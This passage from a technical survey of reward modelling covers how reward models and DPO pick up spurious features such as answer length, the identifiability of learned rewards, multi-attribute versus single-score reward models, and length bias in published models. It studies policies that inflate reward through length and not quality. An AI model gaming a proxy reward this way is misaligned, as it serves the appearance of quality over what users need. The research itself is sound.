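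A model can probably detect length more easily than quality, since a count is a simple feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) links a regression model's reliance on a spurious feature (one that correlates with the label without causing it) to the strength of the correlation and the simplicity of the feature. Correctness correlates strongly with helpfulness, but it is a poor candidate for this kind of shortcut because checking it is about as hard as judging helpfulness.

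### The same effect in preference pairs

The derivation above used ratings. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed DPO, which learns from pairs. They assume that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, and they approximate the loss for small differences in score. With one causal feature (quality) and one spurious feature (length), and with the differences within pairs scaled to a mean square of 1, their solution reduces to:

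weight on length = (2/β) × (m_L − r·m_Q) / (1 − r²)

Here m_Q and m_L are the average amounts by which preferred answers exceed rejected ones in quality and length, and r now measures how closely the two differences move together. Moya and colleagues identify two ways length can get a weight. Preferred answers may be longer on average (mean bias), or differences in length may correlate with differences in quality (leakage). They prove that if either is present, the weight is generically nonzero.

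The important exception to "generically" is when raters follow quality alone and the model measures quality exactly. Then m_L equals r·m_Q, and the two terms cancel. For example, if preferred answers are 0.8 units better on average and r is 0.2555, they will be about 0.20 units longer because good answers tend to be long, and the weight on length is zero. If they are longer than that, the weight is positive. If they are no longer than the rejected answers, the weight is negative, and the policy learns to avoid length.

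Noise breaks this balance. If you replace quality with the noisy signal X in their equations, the weight on length is proportional to s²r / (1 + s² − r²), exactly as it is for ratings. Raters who really like long answers also break the balance, by raising m_L. Collecting more pairs from the same source won't help in either case, because it doesn't change the averages in the formula.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested for this kind of reliance in a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained with DPO to recommend the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and a fixed random term determined which hotel was better. Seven other fields, such as the age of the building, only correlated with the answer. On test pairs with that correlation reversed, the model was right 74.6% of the time, even though its training had included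 500 randomly chosen pairs designed to counteract the irrelevant fields. With 500 better-chosen pairs instead, it reached 92.1%, so the irrelevant fields had been misleading the model. Because the researchers built this correlation into the data, the result shows that the effect can occur in language models but not how large it is with ordinary feedback.

### Many rewards fit the same preferences

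Suppose three answers have quality and length of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). A reward equal to quality, a reward equal to length and a reward equal to their average all give these answers the same scores, so you can't tell from comparing them which reward the raters used. The rewards differ only when quality and length differ. A poor but long answer at (1, 3) scores 1 for quality, 3 for length and 2 for the average.

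*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out how much of this ambiguity remains with unlimited data in sequential decision-making, where raters compare whole courses of action. Inconsistent raters can reveal more than consistent ones. If raters choose the better option more often when the gap in quality is larger, the frequency of each choice shows the size of the gap, while perfectly consistent choices show only which option is better. Recovering the size of the gap requires knowing the exact form of the inconsistency and seeing every comparison many times, and real feedback datasets meet neither condition.

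Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that if raters see everything relevant and choose in this noisy way, their comparisons determine the total reward of each course of action up to an added constant, which is enough to determine the best policy. For a chat model, the corresponding constant is added to the rewards of all answers to the same prompt, so it never changes how those answers rank.

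The harmful ambiguity concerns cases that the data don't cover. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons don't constrain the reward for situations that never arise in the training environment. If a model later meets such situations, its scores depend mostly on its architecture and training procedure. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes the result of learning as a set of equally plausible rewards instead of a single one.

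*Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on data like their training data. On other data their scores diverged, especially between models that had started from different pretraining runs. Each policy trained with one of these models became closely tuned to what that model scored highly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward has a low test error but leads to poor behaviour once a policy optimises it. A good score on held-out pairs is therefore weak evidence about which attributes a reward model uses.

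### Telling a cause of preference from a companion

In a causal account, an attribute is a cause of preference if changing it, and nothing else about the answer, would change raters' choices. An attribute can also correlate with preference without causing it, because it tends to appear alongside a cause.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out assumptions that are enough to answer this question from ordinary preference data:

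- **Consistency.** The recorded choice is the one the rater would make when shown that prompt and those two answers.
- **Unconfoundedness.** No unrecorded fact about the raters affects both the texts they see and the choices they make. Medical experts would violate this if they asked specialised questions, received answers full of jargon and also happened to like jargon.
- **Latent sufficiency.** A manageable set of features captures everything in the text that affects the choice.
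- **Latent positivity.** Every combination of those features can occur. Complete answers are rarely short, so data on answers that are both complete and succinct will be thin.

The last two assumptions replace a requirement that no dataset could meet, that every possible pair of texts has some chance of appearing. They are still demanding, because a model must find the relevant features itself, and if it misses a cause, it will assign that cause's effect to something correlated with it. The value of a feature can also depend on the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, whose ideal level is higher for a summary than for creative writing. They note that the assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and that data from several sources may allow weaker ones.

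### What happens when attributes rarely disagree

To test the importance of positivity, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They labelled pairs using a reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They trained the reward model on only the texts and labels, not the two scores. The model was a small network on top of fixed text representations from Llama 3 8B. Each of its four training sets contained 15,000 pairs, and the sets differed in how strongly the two attributes correlated within pairs.

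The conflict rate is the share of pairs in which two attributes favour different answers. For normally distributed attributes with correlation ρ, it equals 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π. These pairs matter most, because a model can label all the others correctly without having learned how much each attribute counts.

| Correlation in training | Conflict rate from the formula | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
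|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on similar pairs and by 6.7 points on conflicting ones. The difference between the last two columns overstates the harm from the correlation, because conflicting pairs were harder even for the model trained without any correlation, probably because the two attributes partly cancel out and leave a smaller gap in reward. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the third row is the closest to ordinary use of the dataset.

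The formula for the conflict rate can be far off for real ratings. For HelpSteer, where complexity and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.24, it predicts conflict in 42% of pairs, about twice the 20% that *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* reports. Tied ratings and the pooling of prompts may each explain part of the gap. Counting conflicting pairs is safer than inferring their number from a correlation.

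Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the loss of accuracy as a statistical problem that unlimited data could in principle solve, while Moya and colleagues find that more data doesn't help. The two results are compatible because they concern different causes of error. More pairs help when the model can detect both attributes and has been trained on too few examples where they conflict, but not when its estimate of quality stays noisy or the labels themselves reward length.

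### When the raters' goal depends on the prompt

A second experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested unconfoundedness. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in another, and the two parts have different prompts. A model could therefore confuse the type of prompt with the standard raters applied. The researchers used a version with artificial labels for both standards in both parts, and varied the share of training pairs in which the standard matched the prompt type.

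They compared three reward models. The base model received the standard as an extra input. The multihead model had a shared representation and a separate output for each standard. The adversarial model added a network trained to predict the standard from the shared representation, and training changed the representation to make that prediction fail. The table gives accuracy on mismatched pairs, such as a harmful request judged for helpfulness.

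| Training pairs that matched | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When as few as 10% of pairs were mismatched, the adversarial model did better than the base model by three points. With no mismatched pairs, it did slightly worse, although it was the most accurate of the three models on matched pairs, at 68.4%. The better architecture learned more from the few informative examples but couldn't replace them. For the same reason, helpfulness ratings collected only on everyday requests are a poor basis for predicting which answer raters would find more helpful when a request is harmful.

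### Changing one attribute of an answer

Interventions are a more direct test than correlations, at least for a reward model, which can score any text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to change one attribute and compared the scores. Rewriting has side effects, so they had each rewrite rewritten again and compared the scores of the two rewrites.

One of their examples is a film review that begins with a vowel and is full of typing errors. The reward model gave it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. The opening letter had made no difference, although the first two scores alone would suggest that the reward model penalized opening vowels.

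Reber and colleagues also varied the correlation between complexity and helpfulness in samples from HelpSteer. The effect estimated by comparing average scores changed from sample to sample, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed stable. For several leading reward models of the time, including FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, simple comparisons suggested much larger effects of length and complexity than the causal estimates did. Reber and colleagues conclude that apparent length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

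The method assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions. That assumption is doubtful for length, because a longer rewrite usually adds content and a shorter one removes it. The estimated effect of length may therefore include some effect of content.

### Representing, scoring and producing

"The model learned about verbosity" can mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

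| Meaning | What is true of the model | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Representing | Its internal activations contain information about the attribute | Train a simple predictor on the activations |
| Scoring | Its score changes when only that attribute changes | Edit the attribute and compare scores |
| Producing | Its answers contain more of the attribute after training | Rate or count the attribute in new answers |

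A model can represent an attribute without using it to score responses. In the noise-free case above, the model has an exact measure of length but gives it zero weight. The five-output reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 feeds one representation to every output. That representation must contain information about verbosity for the verbosity output to work, but the helpfulness output can ignore it. Pretrained language models probably represent length and vocabulary before any feedback training, so finding these in a reward model's activations is little evidence of what the feedback taught it.

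Some methods for removing spurious features assume that a network has learned both the true signal and the spurious feature but weights them badly in its last layer, and that a small correction there would be enough. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes such assumptions as tenuous. If training on the shortcut has kept the network from learning the true signal, new weights in the last layer can't recover it.

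Even if a reward model's scores depend on an attribute, the policy trained with it may not produce more of that attribute. A strong KL penalty may keep the policy close to its starting point. If the attribute is length, longer answers may lose more reward through errors than they gain by being longer. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute carries over to a language model trained with it.

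A policy can also produce more of an attribute that the reward ignores. In the selection example, the score was the helpfulness rating alone, but verbosity still rose by 0.24 points because the more helpful answers tended to be wordier. Answers can therefore get longer after training even if the reward model has no preference for length.

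## Is a reward model better trained on helpfulness alone or on every attribute?

Whether a reward model is trained on helpfulness alone or on every attribute seems to make little difference to how well it ranks answers. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained two regression reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the HelpSteer2 ratings, one to predict only helpfulness and the other to predict all five attributes. The helpfulness-only model did slightly better on RewardBench overall, but not in every category.

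| Category | What the model must tell apart | Helpfulness only | All five attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | A good answer from a bad one | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Chat-Hard | A great answer from a good one | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Safety | Refusing an unsafe request from complying | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Reasoning | Correct maths and code from incorrect | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| Overall | Mean of the four | 93.0% | 92.4% |

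A gap of 0.6 points could easily be chance. If the two models disagreed on 5% of the 2,985 comparisons, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.4 points from the choice of test questions alone. Small changes to the training data have effects of similar size. When Wang and colleagues removed training prompts that also appear in RewardBench, a related model's score fell from 93.7% to 93.3%.

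The five-output model also had an advantage that the table doesn't show. The researchers used RewardBench scores to choose between saved versions of both models, but for the five-output model they also used them to choose the weights that combine its outputs. They tried every weight from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million combinations, and the model still came second. One of those combinations gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and everything else 0, so the helpfulness output can't have scored above 92.4% on its own. There is therefore no sign that the other four ratings made that output better at ranking.

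Wang and colleagues prefer the single output partly for convenience, because it needs no attribute weights and avoids conflicts between attributes. The extra outputs are useful to a developer who wants to know why an answer scored well or to filter training data by an attribute such as complexity.

### What a ranking score leaves out

RewardBench checks only which of two answers scores higher. A model could give a good deal of credit for length and still pass, as long as this rarely changes the order. Another benchmark, RM-Bench, is more revealing because it varies style separately. In its easy pairs the better answer is detailed and the worse one concise, in its normal pairs the styles match, and in its hard pairs the better answer is the concise one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested nine published reward models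 on it, including these four:

| Model | Outputs | RewardBench | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 93.1% | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1 | 90.2% | 82.6% | 71.6% | 50.7% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 5 | 92.0% | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 19 | 90.4% | 82.5% | 70.8% | 50.1% |

The Skywork and Nemotron models are about a point apart on RewardBench, but Skywork's accuracy falls by 42 points from easy to hard pairs, while Nemotron's falls by 25. On hard pairs, Skywork picks the worse answer more often than the better one.

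This result can't be credited to Nemotron's five outputs, because the model is also about 40 times the size of Skywork's and was trained on different data. ArmoRM, with 19 outputs, and InternLM2, with one, both lose 32 points between easy and hard pairs. Finding out whether extra outputs reduce dependence on style would require running a test like this on the two models that Wang and colleagues trained.

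### Does predicting verbosity separate it from quality?

In the paper that introduced HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model trained to predict verbosity as a separate output can learn to tell it apart from quality, while one trained only on binary preferences may mistake length for quality. They offer this as one reason for their model's good results, but their main experiments don't include a version without the verbosity output.

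The argument fails in the simplest case. Suppose the network stays fixed and training adjusts only the final linear layer. The loss is then a sum of five squared errors, and each depends only on the weights of its own output. The weights that best predict helpfulness are therefore the same whether or not the model also predicts verbosity. If length helps predict helpfulness ratings, the helpfulness output will use it either way.

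In practice, training changes the whole network, so verbosity ratings can affect the helpfulness output through the shared representation. They could make that output depend more on length or less. The noisy judge in the earlier example had an exact measure of length and gave it a weight of 0.13. Now suppose the network's measure of length also has noise, with a variance of 1. The best weight on length is then 0.065. If training on verbosity made the measure exact, the helpfulness output would depend on length twice as much as before.

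The other ratings might help more. Correctness ratings could teach the network to recognise quality better, and halving the noise in the quality signal would lower the weight on length from 0.13 to 0.09. The verbosity output itself gives developers an estimate of wordiness that they can later subtract from the score.

Zhang and colleagues report figures that allow a rough check. They trained one model on the five HelpSteer2 ratings and another on those ratings plus 40,000 preference pairs. For RM-Bench, they then recorded how far each output scored the better answer above the worse one. These are the average differences, in normalised units, for the helpfulness output:

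| RM-Bench pairs | Ratings only | Ratings and preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (better answer is detailed) | −0.11 | 0.57 |
| Normal (same style) | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Hard (better answer is concise) | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The first model's helpfulness output leans towards concise answers and the second model's towards detailed ones, although both models also had a verbosity output. If the helpfulness output were independent of style, the three differences in a column would be about equal. Extra detail can be helpful, which may justify some of the second model's leaning, but that can't explain why the first model leans the other way.

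The verbosity outputs were also strange. In the first model, the average difference in verbosity was close to zero for all three kinds of pair. The second model scored the concise answers as more verbose than the detailed ones, by 0.30 on easy pairs and 0.33 on hard pairs. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this. Unless there is a sign error, an output trained on verbosity ratings predicted length poorly on new data.

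### Training on preferences and ratings together

A reward model can be trained on overall judgments and attribute ratings at once. Zhang and colleagues proposed this because preference pairs are plentiful and attribute ratings by people are scarce. Their model, SMORM, is one network with a linear output for a single Bradley–Terry score, which learns from preference pairs, and a set of linear outputs for the attributes, which learn from ratings. Training minimises the sum of the usual Bradley–Terry and regression losses, and the rated answers can come from a different dataset than the preference pairs. After training, a developer can use the preference score, the mean of the attribute outputs, or the average of those two.

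The paper supports this design with two theorems. The first concerns the link between the two sets of outputs. If preference scores and attribute ratings correlate positively overall, then for every answer:

mean attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

Here c and ε are constants that depend on the data and the network. If c were 0.5 and ε were 0.2, a preference score of 2 would guarantee a mean attribute score of at least 0.8. But the guarantee is weak. If ε were 1, with the same c, that preference score would guarantee only a mean of at least 0. A bound on the mean also barely constrains any one attribute, because a high verbosity score can offset a low correctness score.

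According to the second theorem, training on both the preference pairs and the ratings should give more precise estimates of the shared network's parameters than training on either one, because both carry information about those parameters. This holds for very large samples and assumes that a single network can fit both tasks without bias. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attributes correlate positively with overall preference, but each attribute contributes a squared term in their proof, so one with a negative correlation would add information too. More precise estimates don't necessarily reduce reliance on length, as the noisy judge shows.

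The experiments are more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, on preference pairs from Unified-Feedback, with and without the HelpSteer2 ratings. They tested the preference score on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and on two other sets of comparisons, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

| Preference pairs | Trained on | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
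|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Preferences only | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Preferences and ratings | 76.0% | 83.2% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Preferences only | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Preferences and ratings | 72.9% | 77.4% | 73.0% |

Adding the ratings helped on every benchmark, most of all on HHH-Alignment. But with 400,000 pairs, an ensemble of three ordinary reward models did better on MT-Bench, reaching 73.7%.

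The researchers also tested best-of-n selection on prompts from a different dataset. They trained the reward models on Skywork's preference collection and HelpSteer2, then used them to select from up to 405 answers to each Unified-Feedback prompt. A larger reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback judged the results. The answers chosen by SMORM's preference score kept improving as n grew. Policies trained on that score with PPO also kept improving. Averaging the scores of separate preference and attribute models worked worse in best-of-n selection than using the preference model alone, apparently because the attribute model was weak. SMORM, which uses a shared network for both scores, avoided this problem.

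It's less clear that the separate attributes caused the gain. The joint models were also trained on about 20,000 carefully rated answers that weren't in the preference-only models' training data. In one experiment, however, Zhang and colleagues converted UltraFeedback's ratings into preference pairs and trained on the pairs with and without the original ratings. Adding the ratings raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's RewardBench accuracy from 52.9% to 56.4%, so new answers aren't necessary for a gain, though both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The ratings also show how much better one answer is than another, which the pairs don't, and a single helpfulness rating might have supplied most of that information. Testing a joint model trained with only a helpfulness rating would settle this, and that comparison is the most relevant to choosing between one attribute and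 five.

Joint training improved the attribute scores more than the preference score. With Mistral 7B as the starting model and 40,000 preference pairs, RewardBench accuracy rose from 66.0% to 79.9% for the mean attribute score and from 68.5% to 77.8% for the preference score. Someone who wants attribute scores but has only a small rated dataset therefore has good reason to add ordinary preference pairs.

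### Turning several outputs into one score

A model with several outputs still needs a rule for ranking answers, and that rule can matter as much as the training. Wang and colleagues chose their HelpSteer2 weights (0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence) because these best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench prompts, so the weights reflect RewardBench's criteria for a good answer. Zhang and colleagues' simplest rule averages all the attribute outputs, which gives verbosity and complexity the same positive weight as correctness.

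The two rules disagree about the pair of answers from Nvidia's guidelines on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. Suppose a reward model predicts the guideline ratings exactly:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | HelpSteer2 weights | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7.60 | 2.4 |
| Full sentence | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6.95 | 2.8 |

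With the HelpSteer2 weights, "No" scores 0.65 higher than the sentence, because the two answers differ only in helpfulness among the three attributes that count. With the plain mean, the same predictions favor the sentence, because it gains a combined three points in complexity and verbosity and loses only one in helpfulness. Adding a verbosity weight above 0.325 to the HelpSteer2 weights would also make the sentence score higher.

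The helpfulness and correctness outputs may already depend on length, so giving verbosity a weight of zero doesn't make the total score independent of it. A negative weight on verbosity could offset that dependence. The grid search in HelpSteer2-Preference allowed negative weights, so it could have chosen one for verbosity if that improved the five-output model's RewardBench score.

Fixed weights also treat every prompt alike, although safety matters more for a question about explosives than for one about algebra. ArmoRM, a reward model from the universities of Illinois and Wisconsin, adjusts its weights to the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built it in three steps:

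1. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already worked as a Bradley–Terry reward model and froze its network.
2. They fitted 19 linear outputs to ratings from eight datasets, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. HelpSteer's helpfulness and UltraFeedback's helpfulness have separate outputs, because people rated one and GPT-4 the other. Most answers have ratings for only a few of the 19 attributes, and the loss skips the rest.
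3. They trained a small "gating" network on preference pairs. It reads the frozen network's representation of the prompt and produces 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1.

The gating network takes only the prompt as input, so it gives all answers to the same prompt the same weights. Because the main network is frozen, ArmoRM is an example of the simplest case above, and its helpfulness outputs would be exactly the same without a verbosity output. Most of the 19 outputs correlate strongly with verbosity, and the gate can't give verbosity a negative weight, so the researchers subtract a separate verbosity penalty from each output.

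On a version of RewardBench with a fifth, half-weighted category, ArmoRM scored 89.0%, compared with 83.6% for the Bradley–Terry model it started from and 89.3% for Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model. Most of the improvement over the Bradley–Terry model came in Chat-Hard (from 65.1% to 76.8%) and Reasoning (from 86.4% to 97.3%), while Chat fell slightly. But ArmoRM added the attribute outputs, the gate, the verbosity penalty and more preference data at once, so the comparison shows that the combination works well but not how much prompt-dependent weights contribute.

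### Do the labelled outputs measure different things?

Learning to predict correctness ratings may differ little from learning to predict helpfulness ratings. In HelpSteer2, a correctness output that simply rescaled the helpfulness ratings would explain 89% of the variance in correctness, so a low prediction error is weak evidence that the output has learned anything separate. Rescaled helpfulness ratings would explain less than 1% of the variance in verbosity. The few pairs in which annotators rated one answer more correct and the other more helpful are a better test of the correctness output. The near-perfect correlation between correctness and helpfulness scores in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* suggests that the two outputs add little to each other in practice.

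*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for looking inside reward models and applies it to ArmoRM and a single-output Skywork model. A reward model's last step multiplies its internal representation by a set of weights. These weights define a direction, and the further the representation points in that direction, the higher the score. The library can therefore split a score into contributions from each of the network's 64 main components.

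Nadaf compared the ten components that contributed most in each of four groups of RewardBench pairs: helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. In the Skywork model, any two groups shared at least nine of the ten components. In ArmoRM, they shared between six and eight. Nadaf concludes that ArmoRM uses more specialised components for different qualities.

That is weaker evidence for separate outputs than it sounds, because the ArmoRM analysis used the average of all 19 output directions and left out the gate. It shows that different kinds of pair engage different parts of the network, but it didn't test whether the correctness and helpfulness outputs respond to different things. The contributions are also a poor guide to cause and effect. When Nadaf replaced components' activations one at a time, the components with the largest contributions weren't the ones that changed the score most.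 The average rank correlation between contribution and change in score was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, based on one pair for each of three groups.

Nadaf also compared the directions for the four qualities using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The values ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM, so every pair of qualities came out as related in both models. Nadaf doesn't specify whether ArmoRM's four directions are its labelled outputs. If they are, at least two of those outputs are nearly the same.

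Nadaf also tested for verbosity directly by extracting a "verbosity" direction from contrasting examples and adding it to each model's internal representation. Skywork's score rose and ArmoRM's fell very slightly. This difference is weak evidence that only Skywork rewards wordiness, because Skywork's score also rose, by similar amounts, for the "confidence" and "hedging" directions, which should be near opposites. The extracted directions probably share some general feature that Skywork rewards, and that feature may have little to do with verbosity.

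## Do reward models favour length, and what else do they favour?

Many reward models favour long answers. In experiments published in 2023, longer answers accounted for most of the rise in reward on two of three datasets. Several newer reward models instead give correct answers lower scores for being long. Jargon, vague claims, confident wording and agreement with the user can also raise a score, sometimes against the judgment of people who compare the same answers.

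### Training on length alone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of preferences and used each reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO. The WebGPT data contain people's choices between long answers to open questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as better. For RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each dialogue, with prompts that made one less helpful.

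Answers grew longer on all three datasets. To measure how much of the rise in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, and compared rewards before and after training within each group. For example, if the average reward rises by 0.8 but answers of the same length gain only 0.1, seven eighths of the rise comes from longer answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula:

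reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

The target length for WebGPT was 156 tokens. An answer of that length received a reward of 1, and one of 78 tokens received 0.5, regardless of content. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 test prompts.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after ordinary PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
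| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the trained reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate for the longest of eight starting answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The formula did about as well as the trained reward models. Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated annotators may favour long answers, but a preference for length alone would not explain the WebGPT results. There, the policy trained on length won 56% of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Training for length must have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is responsible, because repetitive padding would take the policy far from its starting point, so it may learn to add description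 instead. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it hardly changed on Stack.

A policy can therefore beat its starting point with a reward that doesn't measure accuracy or relevance, so such a win is weak evidence that a reward model has learned what people value. Length mattered less for Stack, where more than half of the gain in reward came from answers of the same length, possibly because the starting answers were already close to the length limit.

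### From a small imbalance to a strong preference

The longer answer was preferred in only a modest majority of pairs in the preference data: 55.7% for WebGPT, 59.6% for Stack and 63.1% for RLCD. *RRM* (2024), which proposes a way to train more robust reward models, reports a similar figure, around 60%, for its own training data. But when Singhal and colleagues scored eight answers to the same prompt, reward and length correlated at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

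They looked for an explanation in how the reward models learned individual pairs. On most pairs the two answers' scores stayed close together, so the model had learned little about which answer was better. Where the model was confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, even when it was wrong. Length seems to have been easier to learn than the rest of the task. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a noisy judge of quality gives weight to length.

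Singhal and colleagues also removed pairs until the preferred answers were longer as often as they were shorter. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even after balancing. On Stack, the correlation fell to −0.09 and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. A policy trained with that weaker reward model still beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. Its answers were 148 tokens long, shorter than the starting model's, so useful training didn't depend on longer answers, at least on that dataset.

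### When extra length is extra detail

A reward model can be right to prefer a longer answer, because people often like thorough explanations and some prompts ask for them. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a correction for length but acknowledges that the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate an answer's length from the information it contains. They divided the quality of an answer into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which they measured by the conditional entropy of the text. They had GPT-4 answer the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval benchmark under various instructions, then had it compare these answers with its ordinary ones.

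GPT-4 evidently did not judge answers by length alone. Answers tripled in length by repetition lost more often than they won, and answers full of broad, unrelated detail did much worse than the originals. However, ordinary answers lost to detailed ones and beat concise ones. A prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

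This doesn't show that GPT-4 is free of verbosity bias. Entropy measures how unpredictable a text is, and unpredictable text may still be useless to the person who asked. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 preferred a verbose answer while people preferred a concise one. The experiment tested an AI judge, and a reward model that is worse at recognising padding could behave differently.

Hu and colleagues then compared Tülu 2 models before and after DPO. DPO improved their scores more on ordinary AlpacaEval than on a version where the competing answers had similar lengths. Length therefore inflated the apparent improvement, but the models still improved when lengths were similar.

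### Newer reward models can penalise length

School mathematics offers a cleaner test, because a correct solution remains correct when explained at greater length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tried each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions with more explanation, which brought their average length to 477 words.

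Each reward model had to score the correct solution above the incorrect one. Its accuracy should not depend on whether the correct solution is concise or verbose. The table gives accuracy before and after a correction that removes the "length direction", which the next part explains.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before | Verbose correct answer, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
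|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model, from 2023, favours longer solutions. It couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 83.7% accuracy on verbose solutions reflects a bias towards length and no mathematical ability. The four newer models favoured shorter solutions. Each was less accurate when the correct solution was verbose, by 25 points for the AllenAI model, because they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

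Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove a preference for verbosity. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the same model trained with and without the curated data.

Fein and colleagues lengthened only the correct solutions, so their results show that length can outweigh correctness, but not how the same models would score a long wrong solution. A fairly small model wrote the longer versions, so they may contain new mistakes, and a good reward model should lower its score for those.

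On another benchmark, RewardBench 2, the newer models' scores still rose with length, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. This is consistent with the mathematics test, because the correlations pool answers to different prompts, and some prompts get both longer answers and higher scores. Longer answers may also be better on this benchmark.

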